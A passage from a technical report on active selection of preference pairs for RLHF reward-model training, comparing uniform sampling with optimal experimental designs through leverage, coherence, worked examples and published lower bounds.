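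This invariance holds for plain maximum likelihood but not for an estimate with a penalty or a limit on ‖θ‖, since both depend on the units. Such limits can make some labels unnecessary. In an example from Gajjar and colleagues with two unknown weights, prior knowledge confines the second weight and its label to the range from −0.1 to 0.1. A developer who can tolerate an extra squared error of 0.01 can set that weight to zero instead of buying its label. Their method adds to LΣ a matrix that is large in the directions that prior knowledge already restricts, and computes the leverages from the sum. In the pool (±1, ±0.01), adding 0.001 to both diagonal entries of Σ lowers zᵀΣ⁻¹z from 2 to 1.09 for every pair, as if the pool had little more than one feature.

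### Average error

The gap is often much smaller for average error. In the linear calculation, the average variance over the pool is

(1/L) Σₗ zₗᵀV(π)⁻¹zₗ / n = tr(ΣV(π)⁻¹)/n.

Under uniform sampling, V(π) = Σ and the average variance is exactly d/n, whatever λ_min is. A rare direction has a high variance but little weight in the average, because few pairs contain it, and these two effects cancel.

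A design that targets average error can improve on d/n by a factor of at most μ. To prove this, let u = Σ^(−1/2)z be the rescaled pairs and let W be the average of uuᵀ under the design. The average variance is tr(W⁻¹)/n. No rescaled pair has squared length above μd, so tr(W) ≤ μd. Let w₁, …, w_d be the eigenvalues of W. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

d² = (Σⱼ √wⱼ · 1/√wⱼ)² ≤ (Σⱼ wⱼ)(Σⱼ 1/wⱼ) = tr(W) · tr(W⁻¹).

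Hence tr(W⁻¹) ≥ d²/(μd) = d/μ, so the average variance is at least d/(μn).

Some pools reach this limit. Suppose there is one feature, with z = 1 for nine pairs and z = 10 for the tenth. Then Σ is 10.9 and μ is 100/10.9 = 9.2. Putting every label on the tenth pair lowers the average variance by the full factor of 9.2, from 1/n to 0.109/n. This calculation assumes that the noise is the same for every pair. If the true weight is 1, annotators who give preferences would almost always answer the tenth comparison the same way, so we would learn very little about the weight from their labels.

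The gain is smaller when all pairs have equal length and point along orthogonal directions. Let a fraction pⱼ of the pairs point along direction j, and let qⱼ be the share of labels that a design gives to that direction. The average variance is Σⱼ (pⱼ/qⱼ)/n. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the best shares are proportional to √pⱼ, and the smallest average variance is

(Σⱼ √pⱼ)²/n.

Since the fractions add up to 1, this is at least 1/n, so the gain over uniform sampling cannot exceed d, however large μ is. The table shows the variances, multiplied by n, for two directions that account for 99% and 1% of the pairs.

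| Labels on the common and the rare direction | Common pair | Rare pair | Average over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% and 1% (uniform sampling) | 1.01 | 100 | 2.00 |
| 50% and 50% (G-optimal design) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 91% and 9% (best for the average) | 1.10 | 10.95 | 1.20 |

The G-optimal design reduces the worst-pair variance by a factor of 50 but leaves the average unchanged. The gain on the rare pairs is canceled because the variance doubles for the other 99%. In the linear calculation, a G-optimal design never has a higher average error than uniform sampling, because it keeps zᵀV⁻¹z at or below d for every pair. The two have the same average error when the directions are orthogonal and the lengths are equal.

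Moderately uneven pools show the same difference. If there are 100 directions and the jth most common has frequency proportional to 1/j, μ is 5.2, but the best design for average error improves on uniform sampling by only a factor of 1.5. If the frequencies are proportional to 1/j² instead, μ is 163 and the improvement in average error is a factor of 6.1.

The value d/n assumes that the labels match the pool's proportions exactly. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, computes the cost of random drawing when annotators give scores. If the noise variance is at most σ² (a number here, unrelated to the logistic function) and nothing limits the weights, the smallest worst-case average error that any estimator can guarantee is

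(σ²/n) · E[tr(Σ̃ₙ⁻¹)],

where Σ̃ₙ is the covariance of the n drawn vectors after rescaling them by Σ^(−1/2). Ordinary least squares achieves this value. The only way to improve the guarantee for the same kind of labels is therefore to choose the pairs differently, not to fit them differently.

Mourtada also proves that this value is at least σ²d/(n − d + 1) for every distribution of features, and that for Gaussian features it is σ²d/(n − d − 1). With Gaussian features and d = 100, random drawing therefore makes the value about 11% larger than σ²d/n at 1,000 labels and 1% larger at 10,000. Uneven leverages increase this excess, because a few of the drawn points then determine much of the fit. In a finite pool with more than one feature, the value is infinite, since all n draws might land on the same pair and leave some weights undetermined. Undetermined weights are extremely unlikely once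 n is well above g log d.

The result d/n has a counterpart for preferences that does not involve κ. Suppose the developer measures error by the expected loss of log-likelihood on a new answer to a pair drawn from the pool. For large n, uniform sampling gives d/(2n), because the factor σ′ appears in both the information matrix and the error measure and cancels. *Convergence Rates of Active Learning for Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2015) gives a two-stage algorithm for choosing what to label to reduce this loss. A matching lower bound shows that further rounds of selection cannot improve on the algorithm, apart from lower-order terms. The limit on the gain also applies here, with coherence computed from the vectors √σ′(zᵀθ*) · z, which the developer can estimate from a first batch of labels.

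### Uneven noise

If noise varies between pairs, leverage can affect average error even under uniform sampling. Let vₗ be the noise variance of pair l. For large n, least squares on uniform draws has an average error of

(1/n) · (1/L) Σₗ vₗ · zₗᵀΣ⁻¹zₗ.

If every vₗ is 1, this is d/n. If most of the noise is on the pairs with the highest leverage, it can be as large as μd/n times the average noise variance. Leverage-score sampling avoids the factor of μ if the developer weights each label on pair l by 1/(Lπ(l)) in the fit. Pairs with high leverage then get more labels, but each label has a lower weight, so every pair has the same expected influence as under uniform sampling. The average error is then d/n times the average noise variance, regardless of which pairs are noisy.

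This explains why results in active regression favour leverage-score sampling so strongly. In *Active Regression via Linear-Sample Sparsification*, Chen and Price (2017) allow arbitrary errors in the labels and ask how many labels are enough to bring the fitted model's squared error within a constant factor of the best linear model's. Uniform sampling needs at most order K log d labels, where K is a condition number equal to μd in this report's notation. Leverage-score sampling needs order d log d, and their own method needs order d. Uniform sampling needs at least order d² labels in one of their examples, which fits a polynomial with d coefficients on the interval from −1 to 1.

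These results overstate the gap when the Bradley–Terry model is correct. The variance of a yes-or-no answer is at most 1/4, so when most answers are close to an even split, no pair can be much noisier than the rest. But if the true reward is not linear, its difference from the best linear fit acts as additional noise, which can be largest on the pairs with the highest leverage.

### A reward that is not quite linear

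Suppose that the true reward difference of pair l is zₗᵀθ + mₗ, where the misfit mₗ is never larger than ε in absolute value. To isolate the effect of the misfit, suppose also that annotators report reward differences without noise. Least squares under design π then gives

θ̂ − θ = V(π)⁻¹ Σₗ π(l) mₗ zₗ.

For any pair z in the pool,

|zᵀ(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ ε Σₗ π(l) |zᵀV(π)⁻¹zₗ| ≤ ε √( Σₗ π(l) (zᵀV(π)⁻¹zₗ)² ) = ε √(zᵀV(π)⁻¹z) ≤ ε √g(π).

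The second inequality holds because an average is never larger than the root of the average square. The equality holds because the average of zₗzₗᵀ under π is V(π). Adding the misfit of the pair itself gives a worst-case error of at most ε(1 + √g(π)). *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) proves this for a design with g at most 2d. The ε√g(π) term is at most ε√d under an optimal design and at most ε√(μd) under uniform sampling. More labels do not reduce either bound.

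The factor √d is unavoidable for some pools. Lattimore and colleagues prove that in some large pools, finding an option within δ of the best takes at least ½ exp((d − 1)ε²/(8δ²)) noiseless measurements. For d = 768, that is about 13 billion measurements when δ = 2ε, but about 5,800 are enough in any pool when δ is just above 80ε.

Uniform sampling does better on average error. With unlimited labels, the uniform fit minimises the average squared misfit over the pool by construction, so this average is at most ε². The fit from an optimal design instead minimises the average over the design's own labelled pairs, which can be a small and unusual part of the pool. Lattimore and colleagues describe a similar contrast: when the test cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, the average squared error is of order d/n + ε², with no factor of d on the misfit term.

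For example, suppose there is one feature, with z = 1 for nine pairs and z = 2 for the tenth, and the true reward difference is 1 for all ten. The optimal design puts every label on the tenth pair because it has the largest z. With unlimited noiseless scores, the two fits are as follows.

| Design | Fitted weight | Largest error | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
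| Optimal design | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.23 |

The optimal design has the smaller worst-case error, but its average squared error is more than three times as large.

Preferences add another kind of misfit, because the answers may not follow the Bradley–Terry model for any reward. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) proves that the best Bradley–Terry reward in that case depends on how the developer samples the responses, even with unlimited data and a separate reward for every response. In the paper's setting, both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate against a random opponent equals its true win rate. If the model mispredicts one pair, its errors on the other pairs containing the same response must offset that error, with each pair weighted by how often the opponent is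 sampled. Changing the distribution changes these weights, so the fitted rewards can change too. The theorem guarantees that some other distribution over the same responses gives different reward differences.

The effect can be large when preferences are circular. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75% of the time. If the developer labels the three pairs equally often, the best fit gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If the developer labels only A against B and B against C, the fit reproduces both percentages exactly but predicts that annotators prefer A to C 90% of the time, although the true figure is 25%.

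The weights 1/(Lπ(l)) partly solve this problem by making the fit target the average over the whole pool, whichever design chose the pairs, though they raise the variance when some shares are very small. They work only if every pair has a positive chance of receiving a label. An optimal design that labels at most d(d + 1)/2 pairs usually leaves out most of a large pool, and no weighting can correct for the misfit on pairs that annotators never saw.

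## Pools on which uniform sampling loses by a large factor

Uniform sampling can do very badly when only one pair gives information about some direction, which is when coherence reaches its limit of L/d. The size of the loss depends on the budget and the measure of error.

### One rare pair among a thousand

Mukherjee and colleagues describe a pool of L pairs in which L − 1 are identical and only the last contains the second feature. The two responses have features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in each common pair, and (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in the rare pair. Subtracting them gives the pair-feature vectors (1, 0, −1) and (0, 1, −1). These span a plane, so d is 2, and a linear change of features turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1) without changing the variance of any reward difference.

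Let L and n both be 1,000. Under uniform sampling, the rare pair gets one label on average, and with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.37 it gets none. The optimal design gives the rare pair 500 labels. The worst-pair variance factor g is 1,000 for uniform sampling and 2 for the optimal design, so μ is 500, and uniform sampling would need 500,000 labels to match the optimal design with 1,000.

With preferences, the ratio of the two methods' variances for the rare pair is 500 for large n, whatever θ* is. No other pair carries information about this pair's reward difference, so the variance of its estimate is the logistic factor 1/σ′ divided by the number of labels on the pair. That factor is the same under both methods and cancels from the ratio.

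One label is far too few for the variance formula to apply, but the chance of ranking the rare pair correctly can be computed directly. If the pair's true reward difference is 1, annotators choose the better response 73% of the time. If the developer also picks a ranking by coin toss when labels are tied or absent, the model fitted to 1,000 uniform draws ranks the pair correctly about 65% of the time. With 500 labels on the pair, an error is practically impossible.

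Mukherjee and colleagues use the smallest eigenvalue to derive an error rate of dL/n for uniform sampling, compared with d²/n for their design. The ratio of these two upper bounds proves nothing by itself, but it equals L/d, which is exactly μ.

Uniform sampling and the optimal design have the same average variance in the linear calculation, here 2/n, as in the earlier example with 99% and 1% of the pairs. The best design for average error lowers it to (√0.999 + √0.001)²/n ≈ 1.06/n by spending about 31 of the 1,000 labels on the rare pair. Compared with uniform sampling, this lowers the rare pair's variance by a factor of about 30 and raises the variance of the common pairs by only 3%. A developer who cares about both average and worst-case error therefore has little reason to spend 500 labels on the rare pair, as the optimal design does.

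A developer could also avoid the problem here by removing duplicates, without computing a design. The 999 common pairs are identical, so only two distinct pairs remain, and sampling them uniformly is the optimal design. But high coherence does not always come from duplicates.

### Two groups joined by one comparison

When a single prompt has 100 responses with unrelated rewards, each response has its own feature, and a pair-feature vector has a 1 for one response, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues point out that the pair-feature covariance is the Laplacian matrix of a graph with responses as nodes and comparisons as edges. The labels determine all reward differences if and only if this graph is connected.

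Suppose the responses form two groups of 50, perhaps because two different models wrote them. The pool contains every pair within each group and one pair with a response from each group, for a total of 2 × 1,225 + 1 = 2,451 distinct pairs. The dimension d is 99 rather than 100 because comparisons cannot determine the overall level of the rewards.

To compute the leverages, treat each comparison as a one-unit resistor. The variance of a reward difference then corresponds to the resistance between the two responses. Two responses in the same group are connected by one direct comparison and by 48 routes through a third response. Each indirect route has two resistors in series and so half the conductance of the direct one. The total conductance is therefore 1 + 24 = 25, and the leverage is its reciprocal, 1/25. The pair joining the groups has no alternative route, so its leverage is 1. The leverages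 sum to 2,450/25 + 1 = 99, as they should, and the coherence is 2,451/99 ≈ 24.8.

The optimal design puts 1/99 of the labels on the joining pair and spreads the rest evenly. Every pair then has a variance factor of 99, which equals d, so by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem no design does better. With 10,000 labels, the joining pair gets about 101 under the optimal design and 4 on average under uniform sampling. Uniform sampling has a 1.7% chance of missing that pair altogether, and the developer would then know nothing about how the two groups compare.

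The table gives variances in the linear calculation, multiplied by n.

| Reward difference | Uniform sampling | Optimal design | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair within a group | 98 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Joining pair | 2,451 | 99 | 24.8 |
| Typical cross-group pair, not in the pool | 2,647 | 297 | 8.9 |
| Average over the 2,451 pairs in the pool | 99 | 99 | 1.0 |
| Average over all 4,950 pairs of responses | 1,383 | 197 | 7.0 |

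Unlike in the rare-pair pool, the design barely affects the other pairs, because moving 1% of the labels raises their variance by only 1%. If the developer measures average error over the pool, though, even the best design for that measure improves on uniform sampling by only 0.7%, because the joining pair is one of 2,451.

That average is misleading if the reward model has to find the best of the 100 responses. Half of all possible comparisons are between the groups, and all of them depend on the joining pair. Averaged over all 4,950 pairs of responses, the design is better than uniform sampling by a factor of 7. The average error over the pool is therefore a fair measure of uniform sampling only when the comparisons the model later makes resemble those in the pool.

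The coherence μ grows with the size of the groups. For two groups of m responses, it is close to m/2, so it would be about 250 for groups of 500. It also depends on which pairs the developer allows into the pool. Adding the missing 2,499 cross-group pairs would make all leverages equal and reduce μ to 1, so uniform sampling would match the optimal design.

### A wrong choice on one prompt

A large variance does not always lead to a bad choice of response, but Das and colleagues prove that uniform sampling can. Their Theorem 3.2 gives a case in which a learner draws prompts uniformly, fits θ by maximum likelihood and picks the response with the highest fitted reward, yet its simple regret stays above a constant with high probability. They believe this is the first proved negative result for uniformly sampled prompts in RLHF.

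The pool has L prompts with two responses each, so there is one pair per prompt. L − 1 of the prompts are "good" and one is "bad". The vectors are

z_good = (1, 0), z_bad = (−½, √3/2), θ* = α(½, √3/2),

where α > 0 sets the scale of the rewards. The reward difference is α/2 for both kinds of prompt, so the first response is always the better one. The two pair-feature vectors are at an angle of 120°, with θ* halfway between them.

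The proof combines two events:

1. All n labels fall on good prompts. Each draw avoids the bad prompt with probability 1 − 1/L, so the probability of this event is (1 − 1/L)ⁿ.
2. Annotators choose the better response every time. The probability, given the first event, is σ(α/2)ⁿ. Das and colleagues set α = 2 log(L − 1), which makes σ(α/2) equal to 1 − 1/L, so this is also (1 − 1/L)ⁿ.

Both events occur with probability (1 − 1/L)²ⁿ, which is at least 1 − 2n/L.

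When they do, the log-likelihood is −n log(1 + e^(−θ₁)). It increases with the first weight and does not depend on the second, so maximising it over weight vectors of length at most α gives θ̂ = (α, 0). The fitted reward difference is α on the good prompts, which has the right sign. On the bad prompt it is −α/2, so the learner picks the wrong response there and loses α/2.

With L = 10,000 prompts and n = 100 labels, α is 18.4 and every true reward difference is 9.2. The chance of failure is at least 98%, and the loss is 9.2.

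The result on the bad prompt depends on the angle between z_bad and z_good. If z_bad were (0, 1), the fitted difference on the bad prompt would be zero and the learner would have to guess. Because z_bad points partly in the opposite direction from z_good, the model extrapolates from the good prompts and gets the bad one wrong.

### How far the example reaches

Three features of the example limit what follows from it.

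The reward scale grows with the pool. The loss is log(L − 1) and the length of θ* is twice that, whereas many of the upper bounds above assume that θ* has length at most 1. At L = 10,000, annotators contradict the true reward only once in 10,000 answers, which is much more consistent than people are. The proof needs this consistency for its second event, because without a unanimous set of answers the likelihood has a finite maximum in the first weight and leaves the second undetermined.

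This limitation is minor because a small penalty on ‖θ‖, like the one Scheid and colleagues use, sets the undetermined weight to zero. With this penalty, uniform sampling can fail even without extreme rewards. Let α be 2, so that every reward difference is 1 and annotators choose the better response 73% of the time. With 100 uniform labels, the chance that none falls on the bad prompt is still 99%. Most of the answers on the good prompts will favour the better response, so the first fitted weight is positive and the model again picks the wrong response on the bad prompt, now with a loss of 1. With 50 labels in each direction, the chance of a wrong choice on the bad prompt is about 3 in 10,000.

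The second, more serious limitation is that the budget has to be far smaller than the pool. With 10,000 prompts, the bound 1 − 2n/L falls to zero at 5,000 labels. The exact probability of the two events is 37% at that point and 0.25% at 30,000 labels. For a fixed pool, the loss under uniform sampling goes to zero as labels accumulate, and the theorem holds only because the pool can be made larger as the budget grows. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the problem becomes trivial once n exceeds L, since the developer can then label every prompt.

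Third, the loss falls on only one of the L prompts. In the example, simple regret is 9.2, but the average loss over prompts is 9.2/10,000, or less than 0.001. A developer whose users send prompts like those in the pool would not notice the failure, but it would matter if the bad prompt represented a rare and dangerous kind of request.

### The adaptive method on the same example

Das and colleagues contrast the negative result with a guarantee for their own adaptive method. Let B be the largest allowed length of θ. Their Theorem 4.3 bounds the method's simple regret, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

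C B^(3/2) √( [d log(Bn/d) + log(n/δ)] · log(1 + n/(λκd)) · κd/n ),

where C is an unspecified constant and λ = 1/(4B²(2 + 2B)²). Apart from logarithms, the bound falls as 1/√n.

The proof relies on the method always labelling the most uncertain pair, so at every step no other pair is more uncertain than the one labelled. The sum of the labelled pairs' squared uncertainties grows only logarithmically in n, so their average becomes small. To use this average, the method chooses its final responses with the mean of all its estimates rather than the last one.

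It would be natural to put the two theorems together and conclude that the adaptive method succeeds where uniform sampling fails. They do not show this for the example. The allowed weight vectors have length up to α, so reward differences can be as large as α, and

κ = 2 + e^α + e^(−α) ≈ (L − 1)² + 2.

With 10,000 prompts, κ is about 100 million. Setting n = 100, d = 2, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the bound on the regret is about 430,000, while the worst possible choice loses only 9.2. The bound does not drop below 9.2 until n exceeds 10 trillion. By then uniform sampling would have labelled the bad prompt a billion times. (The example as written also breaks the theorem's assumption that the weights sum to zero, but placing the same vectors in a suitable plane in three dimensions repairs this without changing any reward.)

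Near-certain answers reveal little about the size of a reward difference, but they reveal its sign very well, and choosing between two responses requires only the sign. This is a reason to doubt Das and colleagues' view that the factor √κ is unavoidable when regret is measured in rewards rather than probabilities.

A direct calculation shows how easy the example is once both directions have labels. The optimal design splits the labels evenly, 50 on good prompts and 50 on the bad one. With probability at least 1 − n/L, which is 99% here, all 100 answers favour the better response. Write u and v for the fitted reward differences on the good and bad prompts. The log-likelihood is then

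50 log σ(u) + 50 log σ(v) ≤ 100 log σ((u + v)/2),

because log σ is concave. Moreover, u + v = (z_good + z_bad)ᵀθ, and z_good + z_bad = (½, √3/2) is a vector of length 1 that points in the same direction as θ*. No θ of length at most α can make u + v larger than α, and only θ = θ* makes it equal to α. At θ* the two differences are also equal, so the inequality holds with equality. The constrained fit is therefore exactly θ*.

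The learner recovers θ* exactly only because it is given the true length α. With any other limit on the length, the fit is a multiple of θ* and still picks the right response on every prompt. Two labels, one in each direction, are enough if both are correct.

The adaptive method also finds the second direction immediately. Both kinds of pair start with the same uncertainty. After the first label, the pair in the other direction is more uncertain, so the method picks that pair for the second label. The method works on this example even though its theorem gives no guarantee, and evidence that it helps on real prompts has to come from experiments.

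### When a different estimator can help

The learner in Theorem 3.2 fits by maximum likelihood and uses the estimate as is. Changing the estimator, with the same labels, can sometimes fix a failure caused by poor coverage. Zhu and colleagues prove this using one prompt and four responses, with the features and rewards given below.

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| a₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
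| a₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| a₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n labels, n − 1 compare a₁ with a₂, which gives information only about the second weight. The only evidence about the first weight is a single label comparing a₂ with a₃, which the annotator gets wrong with probability 0.27. When that label is wrong, the fitted first weight is positive and the model ranks a₁ or a₂ above the best response, a₄, which results in a loss of at least 1. The expected loss therefore stays above 0.1 however large n becomes.

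A pessimistic estimator avoids this. It scores each policy by the lowest average reward consistent with the labels, which penalises responses whose rewards are estimated from little evidence. Responses a₁ and a₂ get a large penalty because their rewards depend on the poorly measured first weight. The penalty for a₄ is small because its reward depends only on the well-measured second weight. The loss of the pessimistic choice falls as 1/√n.

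In this example, the share of the second comparison shrinks as 1/n, so the labels do not come from uniform sampling of a fixed pool. But uniform sampling of a fixed pool that contains a rare direction leads to the same situation while n is not much larger than L. If the best response lies in a well-covered direction, pessimism can provide some of the benefit of a better design.

### When no estimator can help

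If the best response itself may lie in the poorly covered direction, pessimism does not help, and neither does any other way of using the labels. Theorem 3.10 of Zhu and colleagues proves this with a lower bound. It measures coverage with a number Λ, an upper limit on √(wᵀΣₙ⁻¹w), where w is the feature vector of the best response averaged over prompts and Σₙ is the covariance of the labelled pairs. For every Λ of at least 2 and large enough n, there are features and a way of dividing the labels such that every policy learned from them has, for some θ*, an average loss of at least

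CΛ√(d/n),

where C is a constant.

The construction has J = d/3 prompts with three responses each. The third response always has reward 0, and the second has reward 1/d + Δ for some small Δ. The first has reward 1/d or 1/d + 2Δ, independently for each prompt, so it is either worse or better than the second by Δ, and the learner has to find out which. The only informative comparison is between the first and third responses. It receives a share 2/Λ² of the labels for each prompt, and the rest go to the comparison between the second and third.

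These labels are too few to tell the two cases apart reliably. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the cases is at most (2Δ)²/8 per informative label. There are 2n/(JΛ²) such labels per prompt, so the total is at most nΔ²/(JΛ²), and setting Δ = Λ√(J/n) makes this at most 1. By a standard inequality, the probabilities of choosing wrongly in the two cases then add up to at least 1/(2e) ≈ 0.18. Averaged over the two cases, the learner is wrong at least 9% of the time and loses at least Δ when it is, so its average loss is at least 0.09Λ√(J/n), or about 0.05Λ√(d/n).

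The theorem requires n to be at least of order dΛ², but if θ* must have length at most 1, this construction needs n of order d²Λ², because Δ has to shrink as d grows.

Suppose that for each prompt, one pair in 200 is informative and the other 199 are copies of the uninformative comparison. The pool's 200J pairs then contain only 2J distinct directions, so μ is 100. With labels in the pool's proportions, as uniform sampling gives on average, 2/Λ² is 1/200 and Λ is 20, so the lower bound is 1.8√(J/n) for any estimator. The optimal design gives half of each prompt's labels to the informative comparison. For large n, ordinary maximum likelihood then has an average loss of at most about 1.2√(J/n), whichever case holds for each prompt. This is lower than any estimator can achieve on this pool with uniform labels.

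An even split gives Λ = 2, so the design divides the coverage factor in the bound by √μ = 10. The upper bounds on regret differed by the same factor. The loss here is an average over prompts, unlike in the example of Das and colleagues. It is large because every prompt has its own rare direction.

Coverage measured by the smallest eigenvalue does not support such a strong conclusion. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, give a two-sided rate of √(d/(λ_min n)) for RLHF with linear rewards, ignoring logarithms, the logistic factor and regularisation terms. Here λ_min is computed from the labelled pairs. The upper bound holds generally, but the matching lower bound can hold only for some pools. In the pool (±1, ±0.01), for example, 1/√λ_min is 100 although uniform sampling is already optimal.

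## Pools on which uniform sampling is nearly as good, or better

If no direction in a pool is rare, an optimal design has little to correct. One such pool appears in a proof that Scheid and colleagues give as evidence for their design. Their Theorem 3 covers every rule for choosing n comparisons, including rules that adapt to the answers. If d is at least 16 and n is at least d², then for any such rule there are responses and a weight vector, all of length at most 1, for which the expected simple regret is at least

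e⁻⁵d/(4√n) ≈ 0.0017 d/√n.

Apart from constants and a logarithm, this is the rate of their upper bound for the optimal design.

### A cube of responses

The proof uses one prompt with 2ᵈ responses, whose feature vectors are the corners of a cube with coordinates ±1/√d. Each weight in θ* is ±√(d/n), and the condition n ≥ d² ensures that θ* has length at most 1. The best response has the same sign as θ* in every coordinate, so the learner has to find d signs. Each wrong sign lowers the reward by 2/√n.

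1. Take two weight vectors that differ only in the sign of weight i. These weights are 2√(d/n) apart, and coordinate i of a pair-feature vector is at most 2/√d in size. The two vectors therefore predict reward differences at most 4/√n apart, whichever pair the rule picks.
2. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of a single answer is at most one eighth of the squared gap, or 2/n. Over n labels, it adds up to at most 2.
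3. By the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, the probabilities of getting sign i wrong under the two vectors add up to at least e⁻²/2 ≈ 0.068.
4. Averaged over all 2ᵈ weight vectors, each sign is therefore wrong at least 3.4% of the time. For at least one of these vectors, the expected regret is at least 0.068 d/√n.

This constant is about 40 times the one in the theorem. Scheid and colleagues bound the total divergence by 5 instead of 2, and they count half the loss from a wrong sign. Their 5 also assumes reward differences of at most ½, which requires n ≥ 16d². The bound of one eighth of the squared gap needs no such assumption, so the rate d/√n holds for n ≥ d².

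Uniform sampling achieves the same rate on this pool. Two randomly chosen corners agree in about half of their coordinates, and comparing them gives no information about the weights on those coordinates. Each squared coordinate of z is therefore 4/d half of the time and 0 otherwise, so Σ = (2/d)I, where I is the identity matrix. The longest pairs join opposite corners and have squared length 4, so g = 4 · d/2 = 2d. The optimal design compares only opposite corners, which doubles the covariance to (4/d)I and halves g to d, the smallest possible value.

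In the linear calculation, uniform sampling thus needs twice as many labels as the optimal design on this pool. With the weights from the proof and large d, maximum likelihood gets each sign wrong about 24% of the time under uniform sampling and 16% under the design. The expected regret is 0.48 d/√n under uniform sampling and 0.32 d/√n under the design.

Theorem 3 shows that no sampling rule can improve on the design's rate for every pool. On the theorem's pool, uniform sampling loses only a constant factor, so the theorem does not show that uniform sampling has a worse rate. The evidence against uniform sampling comes from pools with a rare direction, such as the one Mukherjee and colleagues describe.

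### Every pair among separate items

Uniform sampling is exactly optimal when the pool contains every pair among m items with unrelated rewards. The pair-feature vectors have the same form as in the pool of two joined groups, so d = m − 1. Averaging zzᵀ over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs gives a matrix with eigenvalue 2/(m − 1) in every direction that comparisons can measure. Every z has squared length 2, so

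zᵀΣ⁻¹z = 2 · (m − 1)/2 = m − 1 = d,

with the inverse taken on those directions. The coherence is 1.

Uniform sampling also minimizes average error and parameter error in this case. If we relabel the items of any design in every possible order and average the resulting designs, every pair gets the same share of comparisons, which is uniform sampling. Relabelling does not change any of these errors, and because they are convex functions of the design, averaging cannot increase them.

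These results assume that the labels are spread evenly across the pairs. With 100 items and 300 random comparisons, there is about a one in five chance that at least one item is never compared. A developer can avoid this by using a fixed list in which each item appears in six comparisons. For small budgets, *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) similarly recommends a sparse but well-connected set of comparisons instead of all pairs.

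### Bad pools and bad sampling

Shah and colleagues study how the graph of compared items affects the squared error of the estimated item scores, which is parameter error in this setting. No graph can do better than order m²/n. The complete graph and the star, in which every comparison involves one central item, both reach this rate. The error is at least order m³/n for the path, which compares each item only with its neighbours in some order, and for the barbell, which consists of two groups joined by a single compared pair.

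This ranking compares pools rather than ways of sampling from a pool. The table shows the difference for 100 items. It gives the variance in the linear calculation, multiplied by n and averaged over all 4,950 pairs of items, including pairs outside the pool.

| Pool | Coherence | Uniform sampling | Optimal design |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Star | 1 | 196 | 196 |
| Path | 1 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
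| Two groups of 50 joined by one pair | 24.8 | 1,383 | 197 |

The path is the worst pool in the table, yet uniform sampling is already the optimal design for it. The path has 99 pairs and 99 dimensions, so each pair is the only source of information about its own reward difference, and all the leverages equal 1. Errors add up along the path, so estimates of the difference between distant items are poor. Sending more labels to the middle of the path, where they matter for more pairs of items, lowers the average in the table by only 7%, whereas moving 1% of the labels in the pool with two joined groups removes most of the error. For the path, the developer needs different comparisons, such as ones that join distant items.

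These figures depend on the analogy between variance and electrical resistance. For annotators who give numerical scores, Shah and colleagues prove that parameter error has the order this analogy predicts, and they conjecture the same for preferences. Hendrickx, Olshevsky and Saligrama (2019), in *Graph Resistance and Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, prove a similar result for the Bradley–Terry model. Annotators compare each pair in the graph k times, and the error is relative to the size of the item qualities, which are the exponentials of the rewards. For large k, no estimator has worst-case error below order √(average resistance/k). A least-squares fit to the logarithms of the observed win ratios achieves this order, up to a logarithmic factor and a factor that depends on how unequal the qualities are.

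The graph affects the error for the compared pairs themselves much less. Shah and colleagues prove that this error, averaged over the comparisons, is of order d/n for every connected graph, as in the linear calculation.

The journal version, Shah et al., also tests five graphs with workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers compared the areas of circles, the ages of people in photographs and the distances between American cities. Each experiment used 140 workers, randomly divided among the graphs. The complete graph generally had the smallest error and the path the largest, as the theory predicts. This result supports choosing a well-connected pool, but the experiments did not compare an optimal design with uniform sampling on the same pool.

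### Gaussian features

Language model features do not form separate items, so random vectors may be a better model. Suppose the pair-feature vectors are drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and any invertible covariance matrix. A linear change of features turns this matrix into the identity without changing the coherence. For a pool much larger than d, zᵀΣ⁻¹z is then close to the sum of d squared standard normal variables, which has a chi-squared distribution with mean d.

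A standard tail bound says that such a sum exceeds d + 2√(dt) + 2t with probability at most e⁻ᵗ. Setting t = log L makes this probability 1/L, so on average at most one of the L pairs exceeds the threshold. Dividing the threshold by d gives an approximate upper limit for the coherence:

μ ≈ 1 + 2√(log L/d) + 2 log L/d.

For L = 100,000 (log L = 11.5), the formula gives a coherence of 1.9 for d = 100 and 1.24 for d = 1,000. The tail bound is slightly loose, so typical values are lower, at about 1.75 and 1.2. Coherence grows slowly with the size of the pool. For a billion pairs and d = 100, the formula gives 2.3.

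As in the pool (±1, ±0.01), a small λ_min does not change any of these numbers. At d = 100, an optimal design reduces the worst-pair variance by less than half.

When the feedback is preferences, the optimal design may not have lower error than uniform sampling, because these pools have coherence below the threshold κ/4, which is about 2.4 when reward differences are at most 2.

The Gaussian assumption favours uniform sampling because it makes unusually long vectors rare, whereas real features can contain them. In a pool of 100,000 pairs with d = 100, a single pair whose vector is five times as long as the others raises the coherence to about 25.

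### One label per pair

All the optimal designs above can assign the same pair to many annotators. If the developer can label each pair only once, a design just selects which n of the L pairs to label, which limits how much it can improve on uniform sampling.

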